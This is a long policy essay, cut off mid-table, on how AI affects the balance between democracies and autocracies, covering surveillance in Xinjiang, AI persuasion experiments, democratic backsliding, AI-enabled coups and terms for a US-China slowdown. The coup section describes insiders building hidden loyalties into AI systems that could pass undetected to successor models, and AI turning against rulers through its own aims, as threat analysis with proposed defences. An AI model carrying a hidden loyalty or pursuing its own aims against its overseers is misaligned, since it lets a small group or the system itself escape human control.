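Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people full-time in a country of 16 million, about one for every 180 inhabitants. China would need about eight million to match that ratio. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026), surveillance is much older than AI, and AI adds a dramatic fall in the cost and labour it requires. Software can recognise faces in video that nobody would have had time to watch, and language models can read private messages that censors could previously only search for keywords.

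Sania and colleagues compare six AI systems, including Sfera, which looks for wanted faces in the Moscow metro, and the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The platform combines many kinds of records to flag people as suspicious. According to a leaked bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019, it flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang in one week of June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to internment camps, which the bulletin calls education and training. Democracies also have some of the features that make such systems useful for repression, such as police access to other agencies' records, so the technology alone does not determine how a government will use it.

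Finding dissidents before they act is harder than finding them afterwards. If 1,000 people in a city of 10 million were planning a protest, a system that flagged 99% of them and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 990 planners and about 10,000 people who had planned nothing. Ten out of 11 suspects would be innocent. A court bound by law could not convict anyone on that evidence. But police who only want to prevent the protest can question or detain all 11,000, though this would give most of them a new reason to resent the government.

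Governments also need people to carry out the arrests, and those people sometimes refuse. In October 1989 the East German security forces in Leipzig stood by while about 70,000 people marched, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. Refusal does not always stop a crackdown. When General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing earlier that year, other officers carried out the order. Today's AI automates repression only partly, because it replaces far more of the people who identify demonstrators than of the people who arrest them. Total control would require machines that can also do the work of police and soldiers.

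### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best evidence that AI helps a government suppress unrest comes from Beraja, Kao and colleagues' *AI-tocracy* (2023). They used a database of world news to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, then matched these with government purchases, including about 28,000 contracts between facial-recognition companies and the police or other public security agencies.

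Local governments bought more of this technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of AI rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it.

Places with more unrest buy more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make the technology look like a cause of unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but is beyond local officials' control. They used a statistical procedure to choose the combinations of thunder, rain, visibility and other conditions that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day. They then checked whether weather that favours unrest had a smaller effect where the police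 already owned more AI.

It did. With everything measured in standard deviations, their basic estimate is

effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × (police AI above the average).

The effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI and 0.69 in one whose stock is one standard deviation larger, so the extra AI reduces the effect by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras reduces it by more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference, presumably because nobody could watch all the video.

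The true reduction from AI alone could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about half. The police forces with the most AI may also have been better at preventing protests for other reasons, since AI, unlike the weather, was not distributed at random. The researchers tested this by looking at AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which should reflect a local government's general competence but not its policing. That AI had no clear effect on unrest. These checks make a real effect likely, though they cannot rule out every other difference between the police forces as an explanation.

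In the year after buying the technology, police forces also hired fewer people and put a larger share of recruits in desk jobs instead of on patrol, as one would expect if AI saves labour.

Supplying the tools of repression also helps companies, according to the study. After a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. About five of these were for commercial customers, and the company became three times as likely to start exporting. Companies with contracts from other public bodies in equally troubled places produced four to ten fewer additional products, depending on the method. A likely reason is that police contracts give companies video and other data they can use to train software for other buyers.

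Beraja and colleagues conclude that repression and innovation can reinforce each other, so an authoritarian government may not have to choose between control and technical progress. This seems sound for facial recognition but may not apply to frontier models, because, as Qian argues, raw surveillance records help little with the later stages of training. Measuring innovation by counting products also gives a small tool the same weight as a breakthrough.

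Fewer protests also do not guarantee that a government survives. The study ends in 2020, before capable language models, and does not claim that AI is yet the main source of China's political stability.

### Who buys surveillance technology

*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same researchers, found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021 in which companies from 36 countries exported surveillance AI to buyers in 136. China had the most deals, with 250, and the United States had 215. The two countries differed more in who their customers were. The table covers the 100 largest economies.

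| Average number of deals per buying country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| With all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| With China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| With the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more in total, partly because they are richer. The researchers allowed for this by comparing surveillance AI with other advanced products, such as robots. Relative to those products, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a weak democracy or autocracy than to a mature democracy. The difference was about zero for the United States. Chinese aid did not explain the pattern.

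The timing of purchases suggests that some governments bought surveillance AI to control unrest. In a year when unrest was one standard deviation higher, weak democracies and autocracies were seven to ten percentage points more likely to buy surveillance AI from China. They did not buy more of China's other advanced technology when unrest rose, and mature democracies did not respond to unrest by buying more surveillance AI.

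Whether the purchases keep rulers in power is much less certain. Of 21 weak democracies and autocracies that bought an above-median amount of this AI in years of high unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 11% of the time. As Beraja and colleagues acknowledge, a ruler determined to stay may buy cameras and weapons and harass the opposition all at once, and the cameras may add little. They also find that elections became less fair where such governments bought American surveillance AI during unrest, although that estimate is less certain. The buyer's intentions therefore probably matter more than the seller's nationality.

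These exports strengthen authoritarian governments more clearly than they strengthen China. A ruler who survives with the help of Chinese cameras is not necessarily a Chinese ally, and the Gulf monarchies buy from both China and the United States while hosting American forces. The data come largely from company announcements, which may leave out embarrassing sales. However, the results barely changed when the researchers excluded American exports from the comparison.

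### Why AI may mislead the rulers who rely on it

Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that AI could make authoritarian governments worse at ruling. In a democracy, a government learns of its mistakes through elections, courts and the press, even when it would rather not. A ruler who punishes bad news does not hear it, because officials report success and citizens hide what they think. If he turns to AI to work out what people want without letting them organise or vote, it will learn from records that fear has already distorted. Its results look objective, so he may trust them more than he would trust an official, and his decisions then affect the data it learns from next.

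False reports helped cause the famine during China's Great Leap Forward. From 1958 officials greatly exaggerated harvests, the government took grain based on their reports, and tens of millions of people starved. An AI model trained on those reports would also have overestimated harvests.

Errors in surveillance data can also perpetuate themselves. Suppose two districts each have 100 secret critics of the government, but the police watch one district twice as closely and so record 40 critics there and 20 in the other. A model trained on these records would rate the first district twice as disloyal, and the government would send twice as many police there. Next year's records would again show twice as many critics in that district, so the ruler would never learn that the districts were alike.

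The historian Yuval Noah Harari took the opposite view in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). He argued that central control failed in the twentieth century because nobody could process enough information in one place, and that AI might remove this weakness. Farrell and his co-authors can reply that more processing does not help if the information is false.

Which view is right depends on the task. Police can check whether a facial recognition match is correct, which may be why the technology seems to work in China despite the ruler's information problem. Satellite images, electricity meter readings and phone locations don't depend on people telling the truth. The economist Luis Martínez (2022) compared official growth figures with the night-time lights that satellites record, and estimated that authoritarian governments overstate yearly growth by about 35%. A ruler could use the same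 images to catch officials who lie to him. But sensors cannot show whether people would support him in a crisis, and somebody still has to be willing to tell him what the sensors found.

China's protests of November 2022 fit this division. Despite some of the densest surveillance in the world, crowds in many cities demonstrated against the Covid lockdowns, and some protesters called for Xi Jinping to resign. Police later used phone data to trace participants, but surveillance had not led the government to act on the discontent before people went into the streets. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks of the protests.

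Self-deception in an authoritarian government weakens the country's economy over time, but it does not necessarily make democracies safer. A ruler who overestimates his support may start conflicts that a better-informed one would avoid.

### Keeping control of the AI

Chatbots are harder to censor than newspapers, because nobody can read in advance everything a chatbot might write. China requires chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee published a test that requires a model to decline at least 95% of a list of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a list of acceptable ones. If users asked 100,000 forbidden questions a day, a model that barely passed could still answer 5,000 of them.

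Censorship rules have not so far done much to hold back Chinese developers, who comply and still stay close behind the American frontier. The rules may cause more trouble as models become more capable. A system that can do its own research may reach a forbidden conclusion from permitted facts, and training it to avoid such conclusions could make it worse at analysis. Censorship also brings back the information problem, because officials who use a censored model get censored advice. A government could keep an uncensored model, but it would have to decide which officials to trust with it.

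Rulers might also lose control of the AI. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that no legal system can hold autonomous AI to account, because a program is not a legal person and does not fear punishment. He thinks authoritarian states are as vulnerable as democracies, just as even the strictest government can't keep polluted air from crossing its borders. His argument is legal theory without data, and it is stronger on punishment than on control, since a government that can still switch off a program doesn't need to punish it.

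The danger is more concrete for a ruler who replaces people with machines. In 1989 one general's refusal mattered little because others obeyed, and a plot against the government would have needed many officers. If one AI system directed the cameras, drones and police, a few engineers or a foreign intruder might be able to disable it or turn it against the ruler. The system might also turn against him itself if it had aims of its own. The more a ruler uses AI to avoid relying on people who might be disloyal, the more he depends on software he cannot inspect, which gives him a selfish reason to be careful with the most capable systems.

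### Influence campaigns and training data

Authoritarian governments can also use AI to influence voters in democracies. Older propaganda campaigns needed staff who wrote the voters' language well, and AI can do that writing cheaply. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues found in *Generative propaganda* (2025) that a website tied to Russia published more articles on more subjects after it adopted AI tools. In a survey experiment, readers found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

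Publishing more does not guarantee a larger audience. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns, including Russian, Chinese and Iranian ones, and that its tools had not noticeably increased the campaigns' reach. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, and the report predates AI agents that can run many accounts with little supervision. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, cite reports that covert operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations with the public.

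State propaganda can also spread through the text that developers use to train their models. State media publish a great deal that anyone can read for free, and censorship removes much of what would contradict it. In *Propaganda Is Already Influencing Large Language Models* (2025), Waight, Yang and colleagues report that text from Chinese state media is common in a large public training dataset. They also report that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. The effect is probably largest in languages whose speakers mostly live under censorship, so it may do more to strengthen rulers at home than to persuade foreigners.

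Evidence that governments can plant false claims in English-language chatbots is mixed. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false stories from a Russian network called Pravda about a third of the time. Later that year, researchers in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* found that only 5% of the answers they collected repeated such disinformation. They suggested that chatbots rely on the Russian sites mainly when better sources have not covered the subject. If so, reliable reporting on obscure claims would be a fairly cheap defence.

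### How persuasive AI is

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans, and first released their results in June 2026. Their four experiments involved 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A comparison group had a neutral chat about something else. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

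| Persuader | Change in agreement compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and length | About 10 |
| AI | About 13 |

The AI's advantage came mostly from quantity. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, its factual claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. This suggests that propagandists need not limit themselves to true claims.

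In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21p compared with a neutral chat, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by about 7p.

Most of the effect faded. In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, the researchers asked 2,782 participants again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A foreign government would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or talk to them repeatedly.

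Reaching voters is harder than persuading them. Participants were paid to stay in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, which few people would do with a stranger online. If a campaign drew 1% of voters into such a conversation just before an election, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.13 points out of 100. If it reached 20%, the shift would be 2.6 points, which could matter in a close vote. Hidden accounts are unlikely to hold long conversations with a fifth of the electorate, but a popular chatbot could. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies which build such systems could gain power by choosing which positions they argue for. A Chinese assistant with many foreign users might therefore be a greater danger than fake accounts. Open-weight models pose less of this risk because a foreign company that runs one can test and retrain it.

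Democracies are more exposed to foreign persuasion than authoritarian states, but usually less fragile when it succeeds. Russian and Chinese operators can open accounts on American platforms, while China blocks most of those platforms at home. Democracies could use the same AI to talk to Chinese citizens, but far fewer of their messages would get through. But voters in a democracy hear many competing arguments, which dilutes any single campaign, and a successful one may change a policy or a government without ending the system. A ruler who claims that everyone supports him has more to lose from a message that reaches his citizens.

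A campaign can also do damage without changing many minds. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had won that round. Nobody has shown how many votes the campaign changed, but the country had to hold the election again.

### What the pace changes

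A slowdown of frontier AI would do little to stop the surveillance that exists today. Cameras, facial recognition and current language models can already partly automate surveillance, and governments can keep installing them at nearly the same pace whatever happens at the frontier. A slowdown would delay the more capable systems that could do the work of police and soldiers.

Whether that delay makes democracy more or less likely depends on how advanced AI would affect authoritarian rulers. Suppose an authoritarian state has a 3% chance of becoming a democracy each year, and partial automation lowers this to 2% for as long as the transition lasts. These yearly figures are only illustrative. The table shows the chance that the state becomes a democracy within ten years.

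| Yearly chance once the transition is over | Three-year transition | Ten-year transition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (total control) | 6% | 18% |
| 3% (as before AI) | 24% | 18% |
| 10% (AI weakens rulers) | 55% | 18% |

If AI eventually gives rulers total control (the first row), the slower transition triples the chance of change before the opportunity disappears. If AI leaves rulers as vulnerable as before or weakens them (the last two rows), going slowly only prolongs the repression. Moving too fast is the more serious error, because a state that misses its chance before rulers gain total control can't become a democracy later, as it still could in the other two cases. Even a modest probability of total control is therefore a reason to prefer the slower transition, although the people who live under these governments would endure longer repression if the fear proved wrong.

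A longer transition is also more likely to include a change of leader in China. Xi is 73, so he could easily still be in power in three years but is less likely to be in ten. Successions divide ruling parties and sometimes change policy, though a successor might be no more liberal. If AI made the government's control complete before a succession, Xi could have far more influence over who followed him.

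Which countries slow down matters at least as much. China already leads in exports of facial recognition and has its own language models, so a slowdown by the United States or other democracies alone would delay total control in China only to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American progress. A joint slowdown with China would delay it more reliably, provided the terms covered AI for policing as well as the training of large models.

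Extra time would mainly help those defending against foreign influence. Propagandists can already use models that write faster than any human, and a slowdown would not change that. But platforms would have time to verify accounts, developers could remove state propaganda from their training data, and voters could get used to the idea that a friendly stranger may be a machine. That last defence may be weak, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Verifying accounts looks more promising because it limits how many people a campaign can reach, however persuasive its AI becomes.

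## Whether democracies stay democratic during a long transition

The balance between democratic and authoritarian states can also shift when a democracy becomes authoritarian or an authoritarian state becomes democratic. The United States matters most because it produces about a quarter of world output and is home to nearly all the democracies' frontier AI developers. If it stopped being a democracy, both countries with frontier AI would be authoritarian, and no lead over China would make up for that. A longer transition gives democracies more years in which they could break down, but also more time to prepare for AI that can replace the people a would-be dictator now depends on.

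### The state of democracy in 2026

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, rates how democratic nearly every country is each year. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. Some countries are so close to the dividing line that the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Between 2005 and 2025, the number of countries becoming less democratic rose from 12 to 44, while the number becoming more democratic fell from 27 to 18.

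About 74% of the world's people live in autocracies, up from 50% in 2005. Much of that rise comes from India, which has about 18% of the world's population. V-Dem now classes India as an electoral autocracy, meaning its elections are not free and fair enough for it to count as a democracy. Counting India as a democracy would lower the share to about 56%.

The non-profit Freedom House scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that freedom declined worldwide for the 20th year in a row, with 54 countries losing points in 2025 and 35 gaining. The number of countries rated Free has hardly changed, from 87 in 2005 to 88 now. But the share of the world's people who live in them fell from 46% to 21%, according to Freedom House's *Global Freedom Declined for 20th Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026), largely because India lost its Free rating.

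Estimates of the autocracies' share of world output depend even more on the method. The Globalist's *The Global Authoritarian Alliance* (2026) puts it at nearly 50% in 2022, double the share in the 1990s. A chart on the data site Voronoi gives authoritarian and partly authoritarian states only 30%, or 40% after adjusting for prices. On the 30% figure, democracies produce 70% of world output, or about 45% without the United States. Nord and colleagues average countries' democracy scores, weighted by the size of each economy, rather than sorting countries into two groups. That average has fallen by more than a third since 2000, to its lowest level in over 50 years.

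Freedom House and V-Dem have both lowered their scores for the United States, but by very different amounts. Freedom House cut its score by three points in 2025, to 81 out of 100, and still rates the country Free. The score was 93 in 2005. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, and the country dropped from 20th to 51st place. V-Dem now classes it as an electoral democracy instead of a liberal one, meaning its elections still count as democratic but its checks on government have weakened.

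Congress's ability to check the president fell most steeply, from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. In 2025 President Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, and he dismissed the independent inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. V-Dem's experts reassess elections only in election years, so the 2025 score still reflects the 2024 vote, which they considered free and fair. The opposition's victory in both chambers in November 2026 suggests that elections still work, and it may restore some oversight.

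### How the scores are made and whether they overstate decline

Freedom House gives each country 0 to 4 points on 25 questions and adds them up. V-Dem asks several experts about each feature of a country's politics and uses a statistical model to allow for some experts being stricter than others. It then combines an electoral score, E, with a liberal score, L, for civil liberties, the rule of law and checks on the government. The formula in its codebook is

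liberal democracy = 0.25 × E^1.585 + 0.25 × L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L.

V-Dem's index gives half its weight to the product of a country's electoral and liberal scores, so a low score on one also lowers what the other adds to the total. A country with an electoral score of 1 and a liberal score of 0.5 gets 0.625, whereas a simple average would give it 0.75. This is probably one reason the United States fell further on V-Dem's index than on Freedom House's.

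Both methods depend on judgement. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at objective indicators, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. Leaders may have learned to undermine democracy in ways these indicators miss, or experts who read constantly about democratic decline may have become harsher in their ratings. Little and Meng think bias probably explains at least part of the difference. They suggest experts based in the United States may be especially exposed to alarming news coverage. Gorokhovskaia (2024), in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*, replies for Freedom House that this does not describe most of its analysts.

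Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested for this bias with 334 of V-Dem's own experts, 88% of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide. Half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in the country they knew best. On a scale from 0 (large decline) to 1 (large improvement), this group rated the country's democratic trend at 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When asked about the quality of restaurants, the experts who had first considered global democracy gave clearly lower ratings than the others (0.63 compared with 0.71). The researchers conclude that experts can keep world trends separate from the subject they know.

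This is reassuring but not conclusive. Only about a fifth of V-Dem's experts took part, most of the researchers work with V-Dem, and one question is a weak substitute for years of worrying news. The size of the global decline is still uncertain. The American decline is harder to explain as bias, because it rests partly on events that anyone can check, and it mostly happened after Little and Meng wrote. The White House disagrees, calling V-Dem "an irrelevant, blatantly biased organization", according to The New Zealand Initiative's *Liberal democracy suffers its great leap backward*.

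### Seizing power without soldiers

A coup today needs the cooperation of many people, some of whom may refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and within about three hours 190 legislators had got inside and voted to end martial law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that advanced AI could remove this protection, because a small group could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey it.

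The simplest way for a head of government to seize power with AI would be to order systems for the army and the civil service that are openly loyal to him. Someone inside an AI company could also build in a hidden loyalty. If AI systems helped to train their successors, that loyalty could spread to later models without anyone else noticing. A few people could also keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons before anyone else had anything comparable.

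Fast progress makes this last danger worse. Anthropic's staff had a head start of three and a half months with Claude Mythos Preview. If AI advanced four times as fast, a head start of that length would put insiders 14 months of normal progress ahead of the courts, the legislature and the press.

The main objection is that governing a country takes physical force, and robots that could replace an army do not exist yet. Armed forces also buy equipment slowly. But drones and control of military networks might let plotters do with a few hundred loyal people what once took thousands, so the danger could arrive well before AI can do every soldier's job.

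Davidson and his co-authors propose defences that include testing models for hidden loyalties, training military AI to refuse unlawful orders, and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems. A slower transition would give more time to develop these defences, but a government must also want them. One company's refusal is a weak check, as the Pentagon showed when it switched from Anthropic to other suppliers.

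Democracies already use AI systems that could make abuse easier. Sania and colleagues studied some of these systems, including American licence-plate readers and British facial-recognition vans, and found that staff in democracies, too, sometimes ignore the rules for human oversight. A system split among many agencies and companies was not necessarily safer, because nobody was clearly responsible for it.

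### Governments that no longer need workers or soldiers

Rulers have often shared power because they needed something from their people. Before the First World War, about two in five British men could not vote. In 1918, after millions had served, Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men and many women. In *Forged Through Fire* (2016), the political scientists John Ferejohn and Frances McCall Rosenbluth argue that governments that needed mass armies had to offer ordinary people political rights in return. If AI did the fighting and most of the work, a government could do without its citizens' military service and the taxes on their wages.

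Critics can point to many exceptions. Prussia, and then Germany, conscripted soldiers for a century before parliament controlled the government, and the Soviet Union had an enormous army and no free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 although they did not serve. The United States ended conscription in 1973 and remained a democracy for decades, so an established democracy can survive without mass service.

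The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue instead in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006) that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. AI could also help a government put down a revolt, so both theories give reason to worry about a government with automated police and soldiers.

Oil states give some idea of what happens when a government does not need to tax its people. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil wealth tends to go with authoritarian government. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. That suggests the order of events matters, and that a democracy is safer if it decides who owns and taxes AI before the income from it becomes large.

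The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, although some of that comes from investments. Workers would lose most of their bargaining power only late in the transition, when AI could do most jobs. A slower transition therefore gives citizens more years to strike, withhold their skills and demand lasting guarantees. They would have to use those years, because the government would need them just as little after a slow transition as after a fast one.

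### Job losses and support for strongmen

Economic shocks can increase support for politicians who promise to override the usual limits on power. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch (2016) studied more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries and found that far-right parties' vote share rose by about 30% on average after a financial crisis. Similarly, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) found that Western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to vote for the radical right.

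But voting for such a party does not end democracy. In the early 1930s, about a quarter of American workers and a larger share of German workers were unemployed. Germany became a dictatorship, while American voters elected Franklin Roosevelt, who expanded relief and public works within the existing constitution. A government's response to job losses may matter as much as the number of jobs lost.

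The speed of job losses matters too. Suppose AI eliminates a fifth of all jobs. Over three years that is almost 7% of jobs a year, and over ten years it is 2%. If people work for about 40 years, roughly 2.5% of workers retire each year, so in the slower case employers could in principle shrink their workforces mostly by not replacing workers who retire. Young people would still find it harder to get their first job. A slow decline may produce less anger at any one time, but it also lasts through more elections, which may give strongmen more chances to use that anger.

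### Emergency powers and slowdown powers

A government that fears losing an AI race may take over development, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Davidson and his co-authors warn that a single national project would give a few officials control of the most capable AI. Secrecy would make it hard for legislators and judges to check how those officials used it.

Courts can act quickly when they know what a government is doing. In April 1952 President Truman seized steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. Courts are much slower when a programme is secret. The American government began to collect citizens' phone records in bulk after the attacks of 2001. The public learned of this in 2013, and an appeals court ruled the collection unlawful in 2015. A three-year AI transition could be over before anyone challenged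 a secret programme in court.

To enforce a slowdown, officials would also need strong powers to license large training runs, inspect data centres and decide who may use how much compute. A government could use these powers against its critics. Nord and colleagues report that Trump threatened to cancel broadcasters' licences over coverage he thought unfair, and that he issued orders against law firms that had represented his opponents. Four federal judges ruled against the orders. An AI company whose next model depended on a permit would have good reason to avoid offending the president.

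The most dangerous kind of slowdown would restrict private developers but exempt a project that answers to the head of government. It would give a few officials exclusive access to the most advanced AI, which would make a coup easier, and it could look like a safety measure. Applying the same limits to government projects would therefore protect democracy as well as safety.

Temporary powers also tend to last. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Expiry dates help only if legislators are willing to let the powers expire. An independent regulator is also a limited safeguard, since a president who can dismiss inspectors general may be able to dismiss regulators too. The longer a slowdown lasts, the more likely it is that someone willing to abuse these powers will win control of them.

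### Three years or ten

Many democratic institutions are too slow for a three-year transition. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. American voters choose a new House of Representatives only once or twice in three years, but five times in ten years. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down Trump's main tariffs, about a year after he began to impose them. Within days he had introduced new ones under a different law. If AI had been advancing at four times the normal pace, about four years' worth of progress would have taken place before the Court ruled.

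A longer transition also gives democracies more time to erode. By Nord and colleagues' measure, a decline as large as the recent American one took more than four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about ten under Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. At those speeds, a democracy would erode less during a three-year transition than during a ten-year one.

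Suppose a democracy has a 2% chance of breaking down each year, however fast AI advances. The chance that it breaks down during the transition is about 6% (1 − 0.98³) if the transition takes three years and about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if it takes ten.

Freedom House's figures give a rough check on the 2%. Of the 87 countries rated Free in 2005, 76 stayed Free for the next 20 years, so about 0.7% lost that status each year. At that rate, the risk would be 2% over three years and between 6% and 7% over ten. Losing a Free rating is also much less serious than a breakdown, so 2% looks high for a well-established democracy. It fits weaker democracies better, since 19 of the 59 countries rated Partly Free in 2005 have dropped to Not Free, or about 1.9% a year. The United States is still rated Free, but after its recent decline, the average for Free countries may understate its risk.

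The example also does not account for recovery. Nord and colleagues list five countries, including Poland and Brazil, that reversed a decline before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia lost democracy and regained it, though Zambia became an autocracy again in 2025. If countries where democracy had broken down had a 10% chance of recovering each year, a country that began the transition as a democracy would have about a 5% chance of being authoritarian at the end if the transition took three years, and 12% if it took ten. Recovery would become less likely if the new rulers could use AI to hold on to power.

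The more important assumption is that the yearly risk does not depend on the pace. A fast transition could raise the risk through faster job losses or an emergency takeover of AI companies. A slow transition could lower it by allowing time for safeguards, or raise it if a government abused the powers it was given to slow AI. The table shows some example combinations.

| Yearly risk if fast | Yearly risk if slow | Risk over three fast years | Risk over ten slow years |
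|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |
| 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| 4% | 1% | 12% | 10% |
| 8% | 2% | 22% | 18% |
| 2% | 3% | 6% | 26% |

If the slow rate stays at 2%, the fast rate has to exceed about 6.5% a year before the slower transition is safer for democracy. That is a demanding condition. But some of the danger does not build up year by year. Once AI can replace enough soldiers and officials, there may be a single period in which a small group could seize power, and the chance of success would depend on how well the country had prepared. If b is the yearly risk, T the length of the transition in years and s the chance of such a seizure, then

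chance of losing democracy = 1 − (1 − b)^T × (1 − s).

Suppose the yearly risk b is 2% in both cases, and s is 20% after a fast transition and 5% after a slow one. The total risk is then about 25% for the fast transition and 22% for the slow one. If s were 10% after a fast transition, the total would be about 15%, and the fast transition would be safer. Nobody can estimate s with any confidence. A slowdown is more likely to protect democracy if governments use its first years to test models for hidden loyalties and to put military AI under the control of more than one institution, because the yearly risk keeps adding up whether they prepare or not.

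## Terms of a joint slowdown that keep the balance steady

The terms of a joint slowdown can shift power between the United States and China. A rule that sounds equal may restrict only the United States, and China may see a rule that preserves the present gap as a promise to stay behind. IFP points out that "pacing", the usual American word for a deliberate slowdown, could cover many different measures. Negotiators would have to settle what to limit, how to divide the limits between the two sides, and what happens when the agreement ends.

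### What to limit

A cap on training compute limits how much computation a developer may use to train a single model. Once Chinese developers reach the cap, the two sides' best models should be about equally good, which favours China. But the cap doesn't restrict how many copies of a model each side runs, so the United States can still run more.

A limit on total compute covers all the AI chips a country has. It slows research as well as training, because researchers need chips for experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how the length of tasks AI can complete depends on compute. In the model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper tests part of this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and finds about the same relationship between training compute and task length in both.

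The effect of a limit on total compute on the balance depends on how compute is measured. Counting chips favours the United States, because Nvidia's are much more powerful than Huawei's. Counting electricity also favours it, though less strongly, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Counting processing power would be more neutral but harder to check from outside. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit the gigawatts of new data centres they build, and argues that even such a coarse agreement would cause a significant delay.

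Negotiators could also limit only the compute that companies use for their own research, including research done by AI. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends such a hard cap. It argues that more familiar ideas, such as bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training, have serious drawbacks when used alone. China would gain most, because the cap would prevent the runaway American lead that China has most reason to fear. The United States would give up the most valuable use of its extra chips, but it would no longer have to worry about a secret Chinese breakthrough, provided it could check that China was complying.

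A joint rule on release dates would favour the United States, because Chinese developers cannot copy models they cannot access. It would also do little to slow AI, so it is a poor basis for a joint slowdown.

### Equal, proportional and converging limits

Suppose the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 1. The United States would then lead by about 11 months if neither side copies the other, using IFP's conversion of 3.25 months per doubling of compute. The table shows how different limits on total compute would change that lead.

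| Terms | United States | China | Ratio | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both freeze | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 | 10.8 months |
| Both halve | 5 | 0.5 | 10 to 1 | 10.8 months |
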